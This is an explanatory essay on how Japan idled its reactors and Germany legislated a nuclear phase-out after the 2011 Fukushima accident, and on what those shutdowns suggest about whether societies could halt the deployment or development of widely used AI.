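# The nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima as a precedent for halting AI

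## What happened at Fukushima, and why does it bear on halting AI?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Fourteen months later Japan had no reactor running, and Germany, which had had no such accident, had passed a law to close all of its reactors. Before the accident Japan had drawn about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany a little over a fifth, so both were giving up a power source that people used every day. The two shutdowns therefore bear on whether a society that has come to rely on artificial intelligence can still stop using it, or stop building more of it, after an accident that everyone notices.

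### The accident

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the accident unfolded. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged the lines that supplied electricity to the plant. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Shutting down stops the nuclear chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay, and cooling systems that need electricity have to remove it. The tsunami then flooded the site and knocked out most of the backup power. Without cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted and their containment vessels failed. Hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea.

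Part of the explanation is that, according to the IAEA, plant operators in Japan assumed an accident on this scale was unthinkable, and neither regulators nor the government challenged them. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had made trial calculations that gave flood levels close to those of March 2011. It was still studying the matter when the tsunami came, and had added no protection in the meantime.

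The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 km of the plant and in some areas beyond. They told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors, and later advised them to leave. The IAEA puts the number of evacuees at more than 100,000. Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* gives about 160,000 for May 2012, which includes people who left voluntarily. Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026) reports that about 26,000 people from the whole disaster region were still living away from home fifteen years later.

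### Deaths from radiation and from the evacuation

Any estimate of how many lives the shutdowns took or saved depends on how many people the accident itself killed, and it is easy to use the wrong number. The police count of 15,901 dead, which Adnkronos cites along with 2,519 missing, is the direct toll of the whole disaster, and the earthquake and tsunami caused almost all of those deaths.

For radiation, the closest thing to an official count comes from workers' compensation. Jiji Press' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* (2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 Japan's health ministry had recognised 17 illnesses among people who worked on the accident as work-related, eight of them leukaemia, and that at least two of the cases were fatal. Older accounts often give a single death. The ministry announced the first fatal case, a man in his fifties with lung cancer,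 in September 2018. Its notice, *「電離放射線障害の業務上外に関する検討会」の検討結果及び労災認定について* (2018), puts his total dose at about 195 millisieverts over some 28 years of work with radiation, and only about 74 millisieverts of that came after the accident.

There is reason to doubt that radiation caused the deaths in this count. Conca (2018), in *No, The Cancer Death Was Probably Not From Fukushima*, objected that the government had decided to compensate a grieving family without showing what made the man ill. The ministry has said something similar about its leukaemia cases. According to *放射線被ばくによる白血病の労災認定*, a column from Japan's nuclear industry association, JAIF, the ministry accepts a claim that meets the dose criteria unless a cause outside work is evident, and does not regard acceptance as scientific proof.

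Residents received lower doses than the most exposed workers. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and expected that any future rise in cancer would probably be too small to discern. Hamaoka, a researcher at Keio University, points out that "discernible" here means statistically detectable. The committee's report inferred perhaps 16 to 50 thyroid cancers among girls exposed before birth or up to age five, but still classed the effect as one that a study would not detect. The true number of radiation deaths could therefore be zero or more than two, and it will probably never be known.

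The evacuation was far deadlier. Japan counts a death as "disaster-related" if the person's injuries worsened, or they fell ill from the physical strain of living as an evacuee, and the authorities certified the disaster as the cause. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) lists 3,810 such deaths nationwide by the end of 2025. Fukushima prefecture accounts for 2,350 of them, including 2,112 people aged 66 or older.

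The agency does not separate people who fled the reactors from people who lost their homes to the tsunami, so 2,350 overstates the deaths from the nuclear evacuation alone, though probably not by much. In Fukushima, 939 of the disaster-related deaths, about 40%, came more than a year after the disaster, which fits an evacuation that went on for years. In neighbouring Miyagi, which the tsunami devastated, only 24 of 932 came that late. UNSCEAR also found more heart and metabolic disease among evacuees, according to a summary by Japan's Environment Ministry, and attributed it to changes in how they lived, not to radiation. These death counts depend on certification, which has been contentious, as Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) mentions.

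The working figures for the accident and the emergency response are at least two compensated radiation deaths and somewhat under 2,350 deaths from the nuclear evacuation. They exclude any deaths that may have resulted from stopping other reactors in Japan or Germany, which require a separate calculation.

### What the two countries relied on

Japan had 54 operating reactors before the earthquake, with a combined capacity of around 49 gigawatts (GW), according to the EIA, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at any one moment. Output is the electricity it produces over a period, and a convenient unit for a whole country is the terawatt-hour (TWh). A 1 GW reactor running nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) produces 8.76 TWh.

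Japan's reactors made up between a sixth and a fifth of the country's 280 GW of capacity but produced 27% of its electricity in 2009, because utilities ran them around the clock when they could and used many of their gas and oil plants only when demand was high. The economy ministry put the nuclear share at 30.8% for fiscal 2010 and expected it to reach 41% by fiscal 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Improvement in Japanese reactor performance*. The government wanted nuclear power to supply half of the country's electricity by 2030.

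Germany began 2011 with 17 reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. The European Nuclear Society's *Power generation nuclear power plants in Germany* lists their 2010 output as 140.5 TWh.

Whether a country can do without its reactors depends less on the year's total demand than on peak demand, the highest demand the grid has to meet at any one time. In much of Japan, the peak falls on a hot weekday afternoon in summer, when homes and offices are running their air conditioners. The reserve margin is the capacity available beyond the expected peak, as a percentage of that peak. If a region expects a peak of 50 GW and has 55 GW of working plants, its margin is 10%. If 8 GW of those plants are reactors and all of them stop, 47 GW remain and the margin falls to minus 6%, so some customers have to use less electricity during the peak.

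Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to about −162 °C, which turns it liquid and shrinks it to roughly a six-hundredth of its volume so that a tanker can carry it. Japan has no gas pipeline from abroad and buys nearly all its gas in this form. Even with its reactors running, Japan generated 27.2% of its electricity from LNG, compared with 30.8% from nuclear power and 23.8% from coal, according to a chart in the University of Tokyo's *Trends in Japan's Electricity Generation*.

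### Four different things called a shutdown

A country that "shut down nuclear power" may have done any of several things, and arguments about AI quickly go wrong if they confuse these.

Japan mostly idled its reactors, meaning that operators stopped them but kept them intact and legally able to restart. No national order caused the shutdowns, and no law required the reactors to stay off permanently.

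Germany chose a phase-out, a legal decision to close every reactor permanently by set dates. It began with a three-month suspension, and parliament passed the law on 30 June 2011, less than four months after the accident. The German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* reports that eight reactors lost their licences that August and the other nine closed in stages, the last in April 2023, almost twelve years after the law passed.

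A freeze on new construction is a much milder measure than shutting down existing reactors. Japan's economy ministry had expected nine more reactors to start up by fiscal 2019. The government could have imposed a freeze by cancelling those nine and leaving the existing 54 running, with no immediate effect on households.

Japan and Germany gave up one way of making electricity without trying to give up electricity itself. Trains and hospitals kept drawing power from the same grid, which other plants supplied.

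These nuclear measures have two main counterparts in AI. A deployment halt withdraws an AI system that people already use. It resembles idling if the developer stores the trained model and could switch it back on, and is closer to a phase-out if a law permanently forbids the system. A development pause stops the training of new systems while existing ones stay in use, much like a construction freeze. A deployment halt is harder on the public than a pause because it takes away a tool people rely on instead of withholding one they don't yet have. The Fukushima shutdowns are mainly precedents for deployment halts.

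AI has no obvious equivalent of the distinction between reactors and electricity. A company that loses one AI model may be able to switch to another supplier's. A company that loses all of them has to rely on its staff and older software, if it still has enough of either. It is an important open question whether halting AI would be more like stopping the reactors or cutting the power.

### The argument from precedent

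Someone who thinks that the shutdowns show AI can be halted might put the case like this:

1. Nuclear power in Japan and Germany was embedded infrastructure, a technology that many other activities rely on from day to day, so that stopping it imposes costs well beyond its owners.
2. Two rich democracies stopped it soon after an accident.
3. They bore the cost.
4. AI is like nuclear power in the respects that mattered.

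Therefore AI, too, could be halted after an accident.

The conclusion is only that a halt is possible. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that halting AI would be a mistake or is unlikely.

The first premise cannot rest on percentages alone, because a country may get 30% of its electricity from a source it can replace within months, or 5% from one it cannot replace at all. In the second, "stopped" and "soon" describe two different cases. Japan idled its reactors within fourteen months, while Germany quickly passed a law to phase its reactors out slowly. The third needs an estimate of what would have happened without the shutdown, since fuel prices and emissions would have changed anyway. It also combines two claims, that the economy coped and that voters put up with the bill.

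The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and nobody can assess it without first knowing which respects mattered. If the shutdowns were possible because other power plants were available, the precedent applies only if AI also has substitutes. If they were possible because many citizens already distrusted nuclear power, it depends on how the public sees AI before anything goes wrong.

The opposing claim is that a halt of widely used AI is politically impossible. The reason given is entrenchment, meaning that dependence, investment and interests build up around a technology and make it harder to stop each year. Businesses reorganise their work around AI systems and stop hiring and training the people who used to do that work, so they gradually lose the ability to work without AI. Investors and suppliers come to have a lot to lose, and they lobby against a halt. When an accident happens,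 a halt would hurt so many voters and firms at once that no government would impose one, however frightened the public was.

Acton, Dalton and colleagues (2011) raised similar worries about nuclear power in *After Fukushima* on 15 March 2011, while the reactors were still out of control. They warned that a major accident could cause a supply crisis in a country that depended heavily on nuclear power, and that overdependence might press decision makers to run reactors in unsafe conditions. Japan looked vulnerable because it planned to raise the nuclear share to half.

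Both countries stopped their reactors anyway, and anyone who thinks entrenchment rules out halting AI has to explain why. They might argue that reactors were less entrenched than their share of output suggests, because the grid could carry power from elsewhere. They might argue that the shutdowns cost more than the governments admitted, and that a country that had learned the real cost would not do it again. Or they might accept this account of the nuclear shutdowns but deny that AI is similar.

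## How did Japan come to have no reactors running?

Japan's reactors stopped one at a time, most of them because a routine inspection was due, and then did not start again. No government switched off all 54, although accounts of the shutdown often describe the Japanese government doing so, as does The Diplomat's *The Challenge to Japan’s Nuclear Restart* (2025). This matters for any argument from precedent, because leaving something off may be much easier politically than switching it off.

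### The inspection rule

Japanese law required every reactor to shut down for inspection about every 13 months, according to Physics Today's *Japan's nuclear energy industry in danger of shutting down* (2012). By comparison, World Nuclear News' *Longer intervals proposed for Japanese units* reported some years before the accident that an American reactor had run for 739 days without a break. At the time, Japan's regulator wanted to keep 13 months as the default but let utilities apply for intervals of 18 or 24 months if they supplied extensive evidence about their equipment.

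After the accident, the utilities kept stopping their reactors on schedule, but almost none restarted. According to Duffield's *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi* (2015), about a third of the 54 reactors were already down for inspection, maintenance or repairs on the day of the earthquake, including three of the six at Fukushima Daiichi. The earthquake and tsunami stopped ten more, which left about two dozen running. Counts for the following months come from the broadcaster NHK, reposted in Beyond Nuclear's *Japan could have zero reactors operating by spring 2012* (2011), and from JAIF, in World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactors await restart approvals*.

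| Date | Reactors running | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the earthquake | about 36 | About 18 were down for inspection or repairs |
| After 11 March 2011 | about 26 | The earthquake and tsunami stopped ten |
| 22 July 2011 | 17 | Two closed at the government's request, others for inspection |
| January 2012 | 5 | More inspections came due |
| March 2012 | 2 | The same |
| 5 May 2012 | 0 | The last reactor stopped for inspection |
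| July 2012 | 2 | Two reactors at the Ohi plant restarted |
| September 2013 | 0 | Both came due for inspection |
| August 2015 | 1 | A reactor at the Sendai plant restarted |

Japan's reactors all went offline in a little under fourteen months, about the length of one inspection cycle. If inspections had been 24 months apart, the shutdown would have taken much longer. A reactor that started up in February 2011 could have run into early 2013, and by then Japan had a government that wanted its reactors running.

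### The request to close Hamaoka

The government did get working reactors stopped at one plant, Hamaoka. It stands on the coast near Nagoya, in a region where a government body put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years at 87%. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had asked the plant's owner, Chubu Electric Power, to suspend all its reactors there until it had built seawalls and other defences. Two were running and a third was already shut down for inspection.

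A reporter asked Kan what the legal basis was. He answered that no legal system existed for such an order and that he had "simply made a request", according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. He said that if Chubu refused, he would keep trying to persuade it.

Chubu's board met over the weekend and agreed to the request on Monday 9 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese plant in harm’s way will suspend nuclear power production* (2011). The company began shutting the reactors down on 13 May. It explained in *Measures to a request for suspension of operation at Hamaoka* (2011) that it could generate nuclear power only with the public's trust, starting with people living near the station. It may also have expected to suffer for defying a prime minister's televised request, because its industry was heavily regulated.

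So the government got a plant closed within a week, although it had no legal power to close one. But Kan had presented Hamaoka as a special case because of the earthquake forecast. Some officials were still nervous, and the news report *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request* mentions a cabinet minister who worried that other plants would stop "in a domino effect". Kan made no similar request for any other plant.

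### The stress tests

By June 2011 the industry ministry was trying to restart idle reactors. It began with two that had been shut down for inspection when the earthquake struck, at the Genkai plant in Saga prefecture, on the southern island of Kyushu. The industry minister, Banri Kaieda, went to Saga at the end of June and said the reactors were safe. Genkai's mayor, Hideo Kishimoto, approved the restart. The governor of Saga, Yasushi Furukawa, signalled he would do the same and planned to decide as early as mid-July, according to *Genkai mayor retracts approval of reactor restarts after 'surprise' stress tests*.

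On 6 July, Kaieda announced that all plants would have to undergo "stress tests", which assess a plant's safety margin against an earthquake or tsunami worse than its designers planned for. Kan told parliament the same day that officials were working out new rules. Kishimoto withdrew his approval. "I made a decision for nothing," he said, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Restart of Genkai reactors put on hold amid distrust against gov’t*. Furukawa decided to wait for the test results.

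In a joint statement on 11 July, *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan*, ministers Edano, Kaieda and Hosono (2011) wrote that the running reactors complied with the law and that the idle ones were also safe under it. They acknowledged that existing law did not require the new tests. The problem, in their view, was that many people still had doubts.

The statement set up two stages, the first of which was an assessment that a reactor down for inspection had to pass before it could restart. A broader second assessment would cover every plant and would be used to decide whether running reactors could continue. According to the news report *New nuclear tests the product of political infighting*, the design was a compromise between Kaieda, who wanted restarts as soon as possible, and Kan, who wanted tests as strict as the European Union's. Kaieda got a limited first stage,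 and Kan got the strict tests in the second.

Even the limited stage was likely to take months, and more reactors came due for inspection in the meantime. NHK reported on 22 July that utilities would finish inspecting 11 idle reactors by August and that nobody knew when any would restart. Seventeen others were still running, and the government had just declared both groups safe, so whether a reactor produced electricity that summer depended largely on the date of its last inspection.

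Reactors took the first-stage stress test while they were already off for scheduled inspections, as World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage* shows. Some accounts reverse this order. VOA, for instance, describes the reactors as shutting down one by one for the tests.

### Local consent

Passing the test was not enough, because utilities also sought local consent, meaning the agreement of the host municipality and the prefectural governor. According to JAIF, no law requires a power company to obtain it. Kyushu Electric, which owns Genkai, asks Genkai Town and Saga prefecture for consent because of arrangements dating from the plant's construction.

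The political scientist Jacques Hymans traces the governors' power to the safety agreements that plant operators negotiate with them. His *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) describes how governors began using that power in the 1970s to demand billions of yen from utilities and the central government. After the Chernobyl disaster and a series of smaller accidents in Japan, many governors came to feel that no payment was large enough. Hymans quotes the researcher Susan Pickett, who thought that only a new act of parliament could override a governor's veto of a licence.

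Governors had no statutory right to block a restart, since a reactor coming out of inspection already had its licence. They could do so in practice mainly because the central government let them. Duffield notes that ministers would not allow any reactor to restart without the support of local leaders. The utilities also had reason to comply, because governors pass judgment on alterations to a plant, and a company that ignored a governor over a restart could expect trouble the next time it needed approval.

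A governor could also keep a reactor shut without needing the power to close it, by waiting until its next inspection and then declining to agree to a restart. The governor of Niigata, whose prefecture has the country's largest nuclear plant, announced that he would not approve restarts even after stress tests.

Local consent is a matter of custom, so it is unclear which governments must give it. When the Shimane plant's operator sought consent years later, the host city of Matsue, three other cities within 30 km and the prefectural assembly all agreed. The governor agreed last, according to World Nuclear News' *First Japanese BWR cleared for restart*. At Genkai, JAIF found that the mayors of four of the eight cities and towns in the 30 km emergency planning zone opposed a restart. Kyushu Electric sought consent only from the host town and the prefecture, and the reactors restarted in 2018.

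Aldrich and Fraser (2017), in *All Politics is Local*, interviewed nearly thirty people involved in restart decisions and compared cases to see which combinations of conditions went with a blocked restart. They found that it took a combination of obstacles to block a restart, and that opposition from courts, the regulator and governors mattered more than opposition from town councils or prefectural assemblies. They also dispute the assumption that utilities simply accept a governor's veto. Their findings cover the whole period after the accident, including years when the courts and a new regulator had become important. Governors had more influence in 2011 and 2012 because the cabinet had made their agreement a condition for restarting reactors.

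### The Ohi restart

The government tried to avoid having no reactors running. The first reactors to pass the stress tests were Units 3 and 4 at Ohi, in Fukui prefecture, and in early April 2012 ministers judged them ready to restart. Ohi supplies the Kansai region around Osaka, which had relied on nuclear power for half its electricity. Fukui's host towns favoured restarting them, but political leaders in neighbouring Shiga and Kyoto, and in Osaka, objected. The Japan Times' *Debate growing over ‘local’ reactor consent* (2012) describes an argument over whose consent counted as local.

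That argument was still going on when Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped for its inspection on 5 May, leaving Japan with no reactor running for the first time in 42 years. The official fleet was by then 50 reactors, since it no longer included the four wrecked units at Fukushima Daiichi. *Complete Halt of All Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*, by CNIC, an anti-nuclear group that wanted the halt to last, says that the government and the power companies had "tried desperately" to get even one or two reactors restarted in time.

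Fear of summer power shortages ended the deadlock. Common Dreams (2012) reported that governors in the region accepted a "limited" restart at the end of May. Yoshihiko Noda, who had succeeded Kan as prime minister, approved it in June, and the two reactors were running again in July. Duffield describes the local approvals as reluctant and the central government's pressure as strong. Local leaders therefore had a veto that officials could pressure them to give up, at least when their own region faced blackouts.

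The two reactors then ran until September 2013, when they too had to stop for inspection. By then a new regulator was applying stricter standards, which no reactor had yet met. Japan again had no reactors running, this time for almost two years.

### Stopping by default

If nobody decides anything, a coal plant usually keeps running. A Japanese reactor did too, but only until its next inspection, after which it stayed off unless someone decided to restart it.

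Each reactor shut down on a date already scheduled, without anyone having to make a new decision. To restart it from July 2011, the operator had to carry out the stress test, two national safety bodies had to confirm the results, ministers had to approve, and the mayor and governor had to agree. Any of them could keep the reactor off by taking longer.

The effect can be large even when most of the people involved favour nuclear power. Suppose five bodies each independently have an 80% chance of wanting a reactor to run. If all five must agree to restart it, the chance of a restart is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the reactor instead runs unless all five agree to stop it, the chance of a stop is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one designated body could order a stop alone, that chance would rise to 20%, still far below the 67% chance that the reactor stays off under the restart rule.

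The numbers in this example are invented, and real officials influence one another. At Genkai, one announcement in Tokyo changed the positions of both the mayor and the governor. But opinion stays the same throughout the example, and only the rule changes.

An AI system that people already use normally stays available until its developer withdraws it or an authority orders it off. Halting it therefore requires someone to decide to shut it down, a decision that Japan's politicians mostly avoided making about reactors.

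### Would Japan have ordered a shutdown?

Japan's government probably could not have shut down every reactor by its own decision, judging by what happened when its leaders proposed much less. In July 2011 Kan publicly called for Japan to give up nuclear power. By Hymans' account, opponents defeated the idea within hours. In September 2012 Noda's cabinet appeared to endorse a gradual phase-out by the late 2030s. *Nuclear Policy and Regulation in Japan after Fukushima* (Vivoda and Graetz, 2015) reports that the cabinet disavowed the plan within days under heavy pressure from business. The government could not keep to the plan even though 48 of the country's 50 reactors were already idle.

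Hymans explains the difficulty by the number of veto players, the people or organisations that must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, the harder change becomes. In Japanese nuclear policy they included the prime minister, the governors, the industry ministry, the utilities and the companies that build reactors. Writing in August 2011, he concluded that Japan's traditional nuclear policy appeared "solidly in place".

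He was right about policy, since Japan never passed a law to give up nuclear power, but his prediction looks badly wrong because no reactor was running nine months later. That outcome still fits his theory that things stay as they are, because a reactor that has already stopped would stay off. A national shutdown order would have had to get past the ministry and the utilities, whereas a restart had to get past the governors.

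Before the accident, the governors could not shut down the country's reactors by themselves. The governors of Fukui, Niigata and Fukushima, whose prefectures held 60% of Japan's nuclear capacity, had called for a national pause in nuclear development, but the national government ignored them. The inspection rule gave governors influence they had never had over running reactors.

Japan might have shut down its reactors even if they had been allowed to run until someone ordered them to stop. Kan got Hamaoka closed without any legal power, and he or a successor might have made the same request elsewhere. Opponents of nuclear power also had little need to campaign for an order while the reactors were stopping anyway, so the lack of an order does not prove that they would have failed to get one. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that a handful of the plants most exposed to earthquakes would have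 closed while the rest kept running. If so, Japan is good evidence that a democracy can leave off a technology it depends on, but weak evidence that it can decide to stop one.

The same default later hindered the Liberal Democratic Party, which returned to power in December 2012 intending to restart the reactors quickly. Koppenborg (2021), in *Nuclear Restart Politics*, notes that only six were operating in 2020.

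## How did Germany decide to close all its reactors?

Germany's parliament voted on 30 June 2011 to close every reactor in the country, the last by the end of 2022. Germany looks like a better precedent than Japan for deliberately halting a technology, because its government and parliament chose the shutdown, whereas Japan's reactors had mostly stopped without anyone ordering it. But the German decision was less abrupt than it seems, because the country had already had a phase-out law for nine years.

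### The phase-out before Fukushima

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed the first phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and put it into law on 22 April 2002. The law banned new reactors and set a fixed amount of electricity that each existing reactor could still produce before it had to close. These allowances corresponded to an average lifetime of 32 years, according to the Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management's *After Fukushima: Consequences for Germany* (2022). Two plants, Stade and Obrigheim, had closed under this law by 2005.

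The 2002 law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still generate, rather than a closing date. A 1 GW reactor with an allowance of 87.6 TWh could run nonstop at full output for ten years, or at half output for twenty, and its owner could transfer part of the allowance to a newer plant. Once the allowance was used up, the reactor had to close unless parliament changed the law. So reactors in Germany, as in Japan, would stop by default, but in Germany they would do so over decades and permanently.

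Angela Merkel disliked this law, and in 2006, the year after she became chancellor, she called it "absurd to shut down technologically safe nuclear power plants", according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* (2021). After the 2009 election, her new centre-right coalition described nuclear power as a "bridging technology" until renewables could take over. An amendment of 8 December 2010 kept the ban on new reactors but raised the allowances enough for existing ones to run an average of 12 more years. In return, the utilities agreed by contract to pay some of their extra profits into a state fund for energy and climate programmes, according to Schulze's legal analysis, *Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung* (2011).

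The expected end of nuclear power in Germany moved twice in a year. Global Issues' *Fukushima Forces Europe To Rethink Nuclear Energy* (2011) gives the original phase-out date as 2022. With the extension, the last reactor would have closed by 2036, according to DW's *Atomic stress* (2011). After Fukushima, a new law restored the 2022 date. Germany gave up about fourteen years of nuclear power compared with the law in force on the day of the earthquake, but much less compared with the law six months earlier, mainly the remaining years of the eight reactors it closed at once.

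In *Fukushima and the Lessons of History* (2012), the historian Frank Uekoetter says he thinks Merkel would not have changed course without the accident, but he calls it an "accelerator" of a decline that had lasted more than thirty years. If he is right, the closest AI counterpart would be a country that had already legislated an end to its AI systems, had recently postponed it, and cancelled the postponement after an accident. Such a country could halt AI much more easily than one starting from nothing.

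### The three-month moratorium

On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake, Merkel announced that her government would suspend the extension for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all 17 reactors. The government also wanted the oldest reactors off the grid during the review. It picked those that had started up in or before 1980, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* (2013). These seven were Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Unterweser and Philippsburg 1. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was newer but already off the grid, and stayed off.

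Like Krümmel, Biblis B in the state of Hesse was one of the eight reactors and was already offline. Its planned outage was due to last from late February to late May. The Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a state parliamentary inquiry, describes two orders that Hesse's environment ministry sent to the plant's owner, RWE, on 18 March. One required RWE to shut down Biblis A immediately for three months, and the other barred it from restarting Biblis B for three months.

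State ministries issued the orders because German states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf. They relied on section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the authorities stop a plant temporarily if its condition could endanger life, health or property through radiation. The federal environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, argued that a suspicion of danger was enough to justify a shutdown under this section.

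Schulze agreed that suspicion of a danger could justify a shutdown order, but thought these orders were probably unlawful. He argued that the suspicion had to concern a particular plant, and nobody had assessed any of the seven individually. The German reactors were in the same condition as before the earthquake, and the ministries had not shown why their age exposed them to any risk Fukushima had revealed. He also doubted that stopping a reactor removed the danger, since the cores at Fukushima had melted after the reactors shut down. He argued that if the government wanted a stricter standard for acceptable risk, it had to ask parliament for one.

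Germany's government got eight reactors off the grid within a week by using a power it may not have had. RWE complied with the order and sued on 1 April. Japan's prime minister avoided this problem at the Hamaoka plant because he only made a request, which gave the company no order to challenge in court.

### Two commissions

The government then asked the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, to assess how well the plants would withstand events worse than those they were designed for. Merkel also created the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply to consider whether Germany should go on accepting the risk.

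The Reactor Safety Commission got its assignment on 17 March and finished in two months. It sent the operators a list of questions and graded their answers. For floods and power cuts, it used three levels of robustness above a basic level, and at Level 3 it considered serious failure practically ruled out. For aircraft crashes, it used three degrees of protection, ranging roughly from the crash of a Starfighter, a light fighter jet, to that of a large airliner.

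An English translation of its summary, attached to Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), is mostly reassuring about the risk of a similar accident in Germany. According to the summary, events that could cause a tsunami like the one at Fukushima were practically impossible there. Every German plant had at least one more assured outside power supply than Fukushima had, and more emergency generators, at least two of them protected against external impacts.

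The results for aircraft crashes were worse. The operators of Biblis A, Biblis B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1 still had to prove that their reactors would survive the crash of even a Starfighter, a small fighter jet. Röttgen told the press that these four reactors would not withstand the crash of a small plane. This went further than the commission, which had found only that their protection was unproven.

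The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* states that the review found no uniform pattern by design or age. Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1, which were poorly protected against aircraft crashes, reached Level 3 for coping with a loss of cooling water because their owners had added independent emergency systems. Both Biblis reactors reached Level 3 for floods.

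The commission also warned against relying too heavily on its grades. It had mostly postulated its criteria because it had no time to derive them, and it had assumed without checking that the plants matched their licences. It rejected combining a plant's grades into one overall score. Its chairman, Rudolf Wieland, nonetheless told reporters that the plants had "a great degree of robustness", according to The Local. The 116-page report made no recommendation on whether the seven oldest plants should close for good, according to Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report* (2011).

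The Ethics Commission worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its members included a cardinal, a bishop, and the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Ortwin Renn. Its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), concedes that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima, but people's perception of them had. Perceptions changed because the accident had happened in a high-tech country, nobody could say for weeks how far the damage would extend, and the plant's designers had not planned for the event that caused it.

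The members disagreed about how to judge such a risk. A common method is to multiply the damage from an accident by its probability. By that method, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as one certain death a year. Some members accepted comparisons of this general kind, as long as they covered every energy source and all the consequences. Others rejected them for nuclear power because they believed that nobody knows the upper limit of the damage, that society cannot learn from nuclear disasters by trial and error as it does with road accidents, and that no one has the right to ask other people to bear such a disaster.

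The commission still agreed unanimously that Germany should close its reactors as soon as it had less risky replacements, above all renewables and more efficient use of energy, and that this was possible within ten years. Members who rejected the comparison thought Germany had to give up nuclear power however it compared with the alternatives, while the others thought it had to because these less risky replacements were possible.

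For anyone who compares risks, this conclusion depends on what replaces nuclear power. The commission thought fossil fuels were also less risky than nuclear power, but by a smaller margin and only if Germany still met its climate targets. It warned that the country could not simply burn more fossil fuels to replace the lost electricity, or buy nuclear electricity from its neighbours. If coal replaced the reactors for long, a member who compared risks would have had reason to reconsider, but one who rejected nuclear power outright would not.

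### Which commission did the government follow?

The eight reactors that closed at once were the same eight that were off the grid under the moratorium, and the government had chosen them before either commission began work. Only four of them had failed to show the lowest degree of protection against aircraft. Krümmel, one of the eight, had shown protection against the crash of a Phantom, a heavier fighter jet, and had reached Level 2 for floods. Gundremmingen B and C had shown the same protection against a Phantom, but they were allowed to run until 2017 and 2021. This record makes it hard to believe the Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management's statement that the new law was based on the Ethics Commission's assessment. It also casts doubt on the view of the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, an American environmental group, which credited the safety review as well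 and called the decision technically sound.

The Ethics Commission had more influence, but the government did not follow all of its advice. The commission wanted an independent parliamentary representative to check progress every year, and thought these checks should guide when each reactor closed. It also said reactors should run only until something less risky could replace them. The law instead set a fixed closing date for every reactor.

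The timing also raises doubts about how much the commission decided. It delivered its report on 30 May, and the government announced the phase-out the same day. Two weeks earlier, while presenting the safety review, Röttgen had said that Germany must find a way to leave nuclear power "as soon as possible". More likely than not, the coalition had settled on the direction by then, and the commission gave it reasons that both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could accept. According to the German Environment Ministry, the government had convened the commission partly to build a public consensus.

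### How three months became permanent

Without a further decision, the reactors could have restarted. The orders for Biblis lapsed on 18 June 2011, which ended the ban on running the plant. In Japan, by contrast, reactors would stay shut unless someone decided to restart them.

The government kept the reactors from returning to service by making its long-term decision before the three-month suspension ran out. It had promised from the start to present a new energy policy within those three months. On 30 May it decided that the eight reactors would stay closed, and on 6 June the cabinet approved the necessary bills. A utility that restarted a reactor on 18 June could have expected to run it for only a few weeks before the new law closed it. RWE had even less reason to hurry to restart Biblis A, which had a planned outage from 17 June until the end of January 2012.

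The suspension also became an argument for permanent closure. The Ethics Commission noted that eight reactors with a combined capacity of 8.5 GW were off the grid, and took this as evidence that the country could replace them. The evidence was real but limited, since it covered only about ten weeks of spring, and the commission acknowledged that other sources would have to cover the peaks in summer and winter. Still, because the reactors were already off by May, the burden of argument had shifted since March from their opponents to anyone who wanted to restart them.

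State elections in late March, including the Greens' victory in Baden-Württemberg, made it politically harder to return to extending the reactors' lifetimes. By the time the Bundestag voted on the shutdown bill on 30 June, hardly anyone in the governing parties still defended the extension. According to Uekoetter, 513 of the 600 votes cast were in favour, and most of the votes against came from the Left Party. Sixty-one Greens voted for the conservative government's bill, a few months after fighting that government over nuclear power.

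The law took effect on 6 August. It cancelled the 2010 extension, restored the 2002 allowances, and for the first time set a final date for each reactor.

| Closed | Reactors |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Unterweser, Philippsburg 1, Krümmel |
| 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld |
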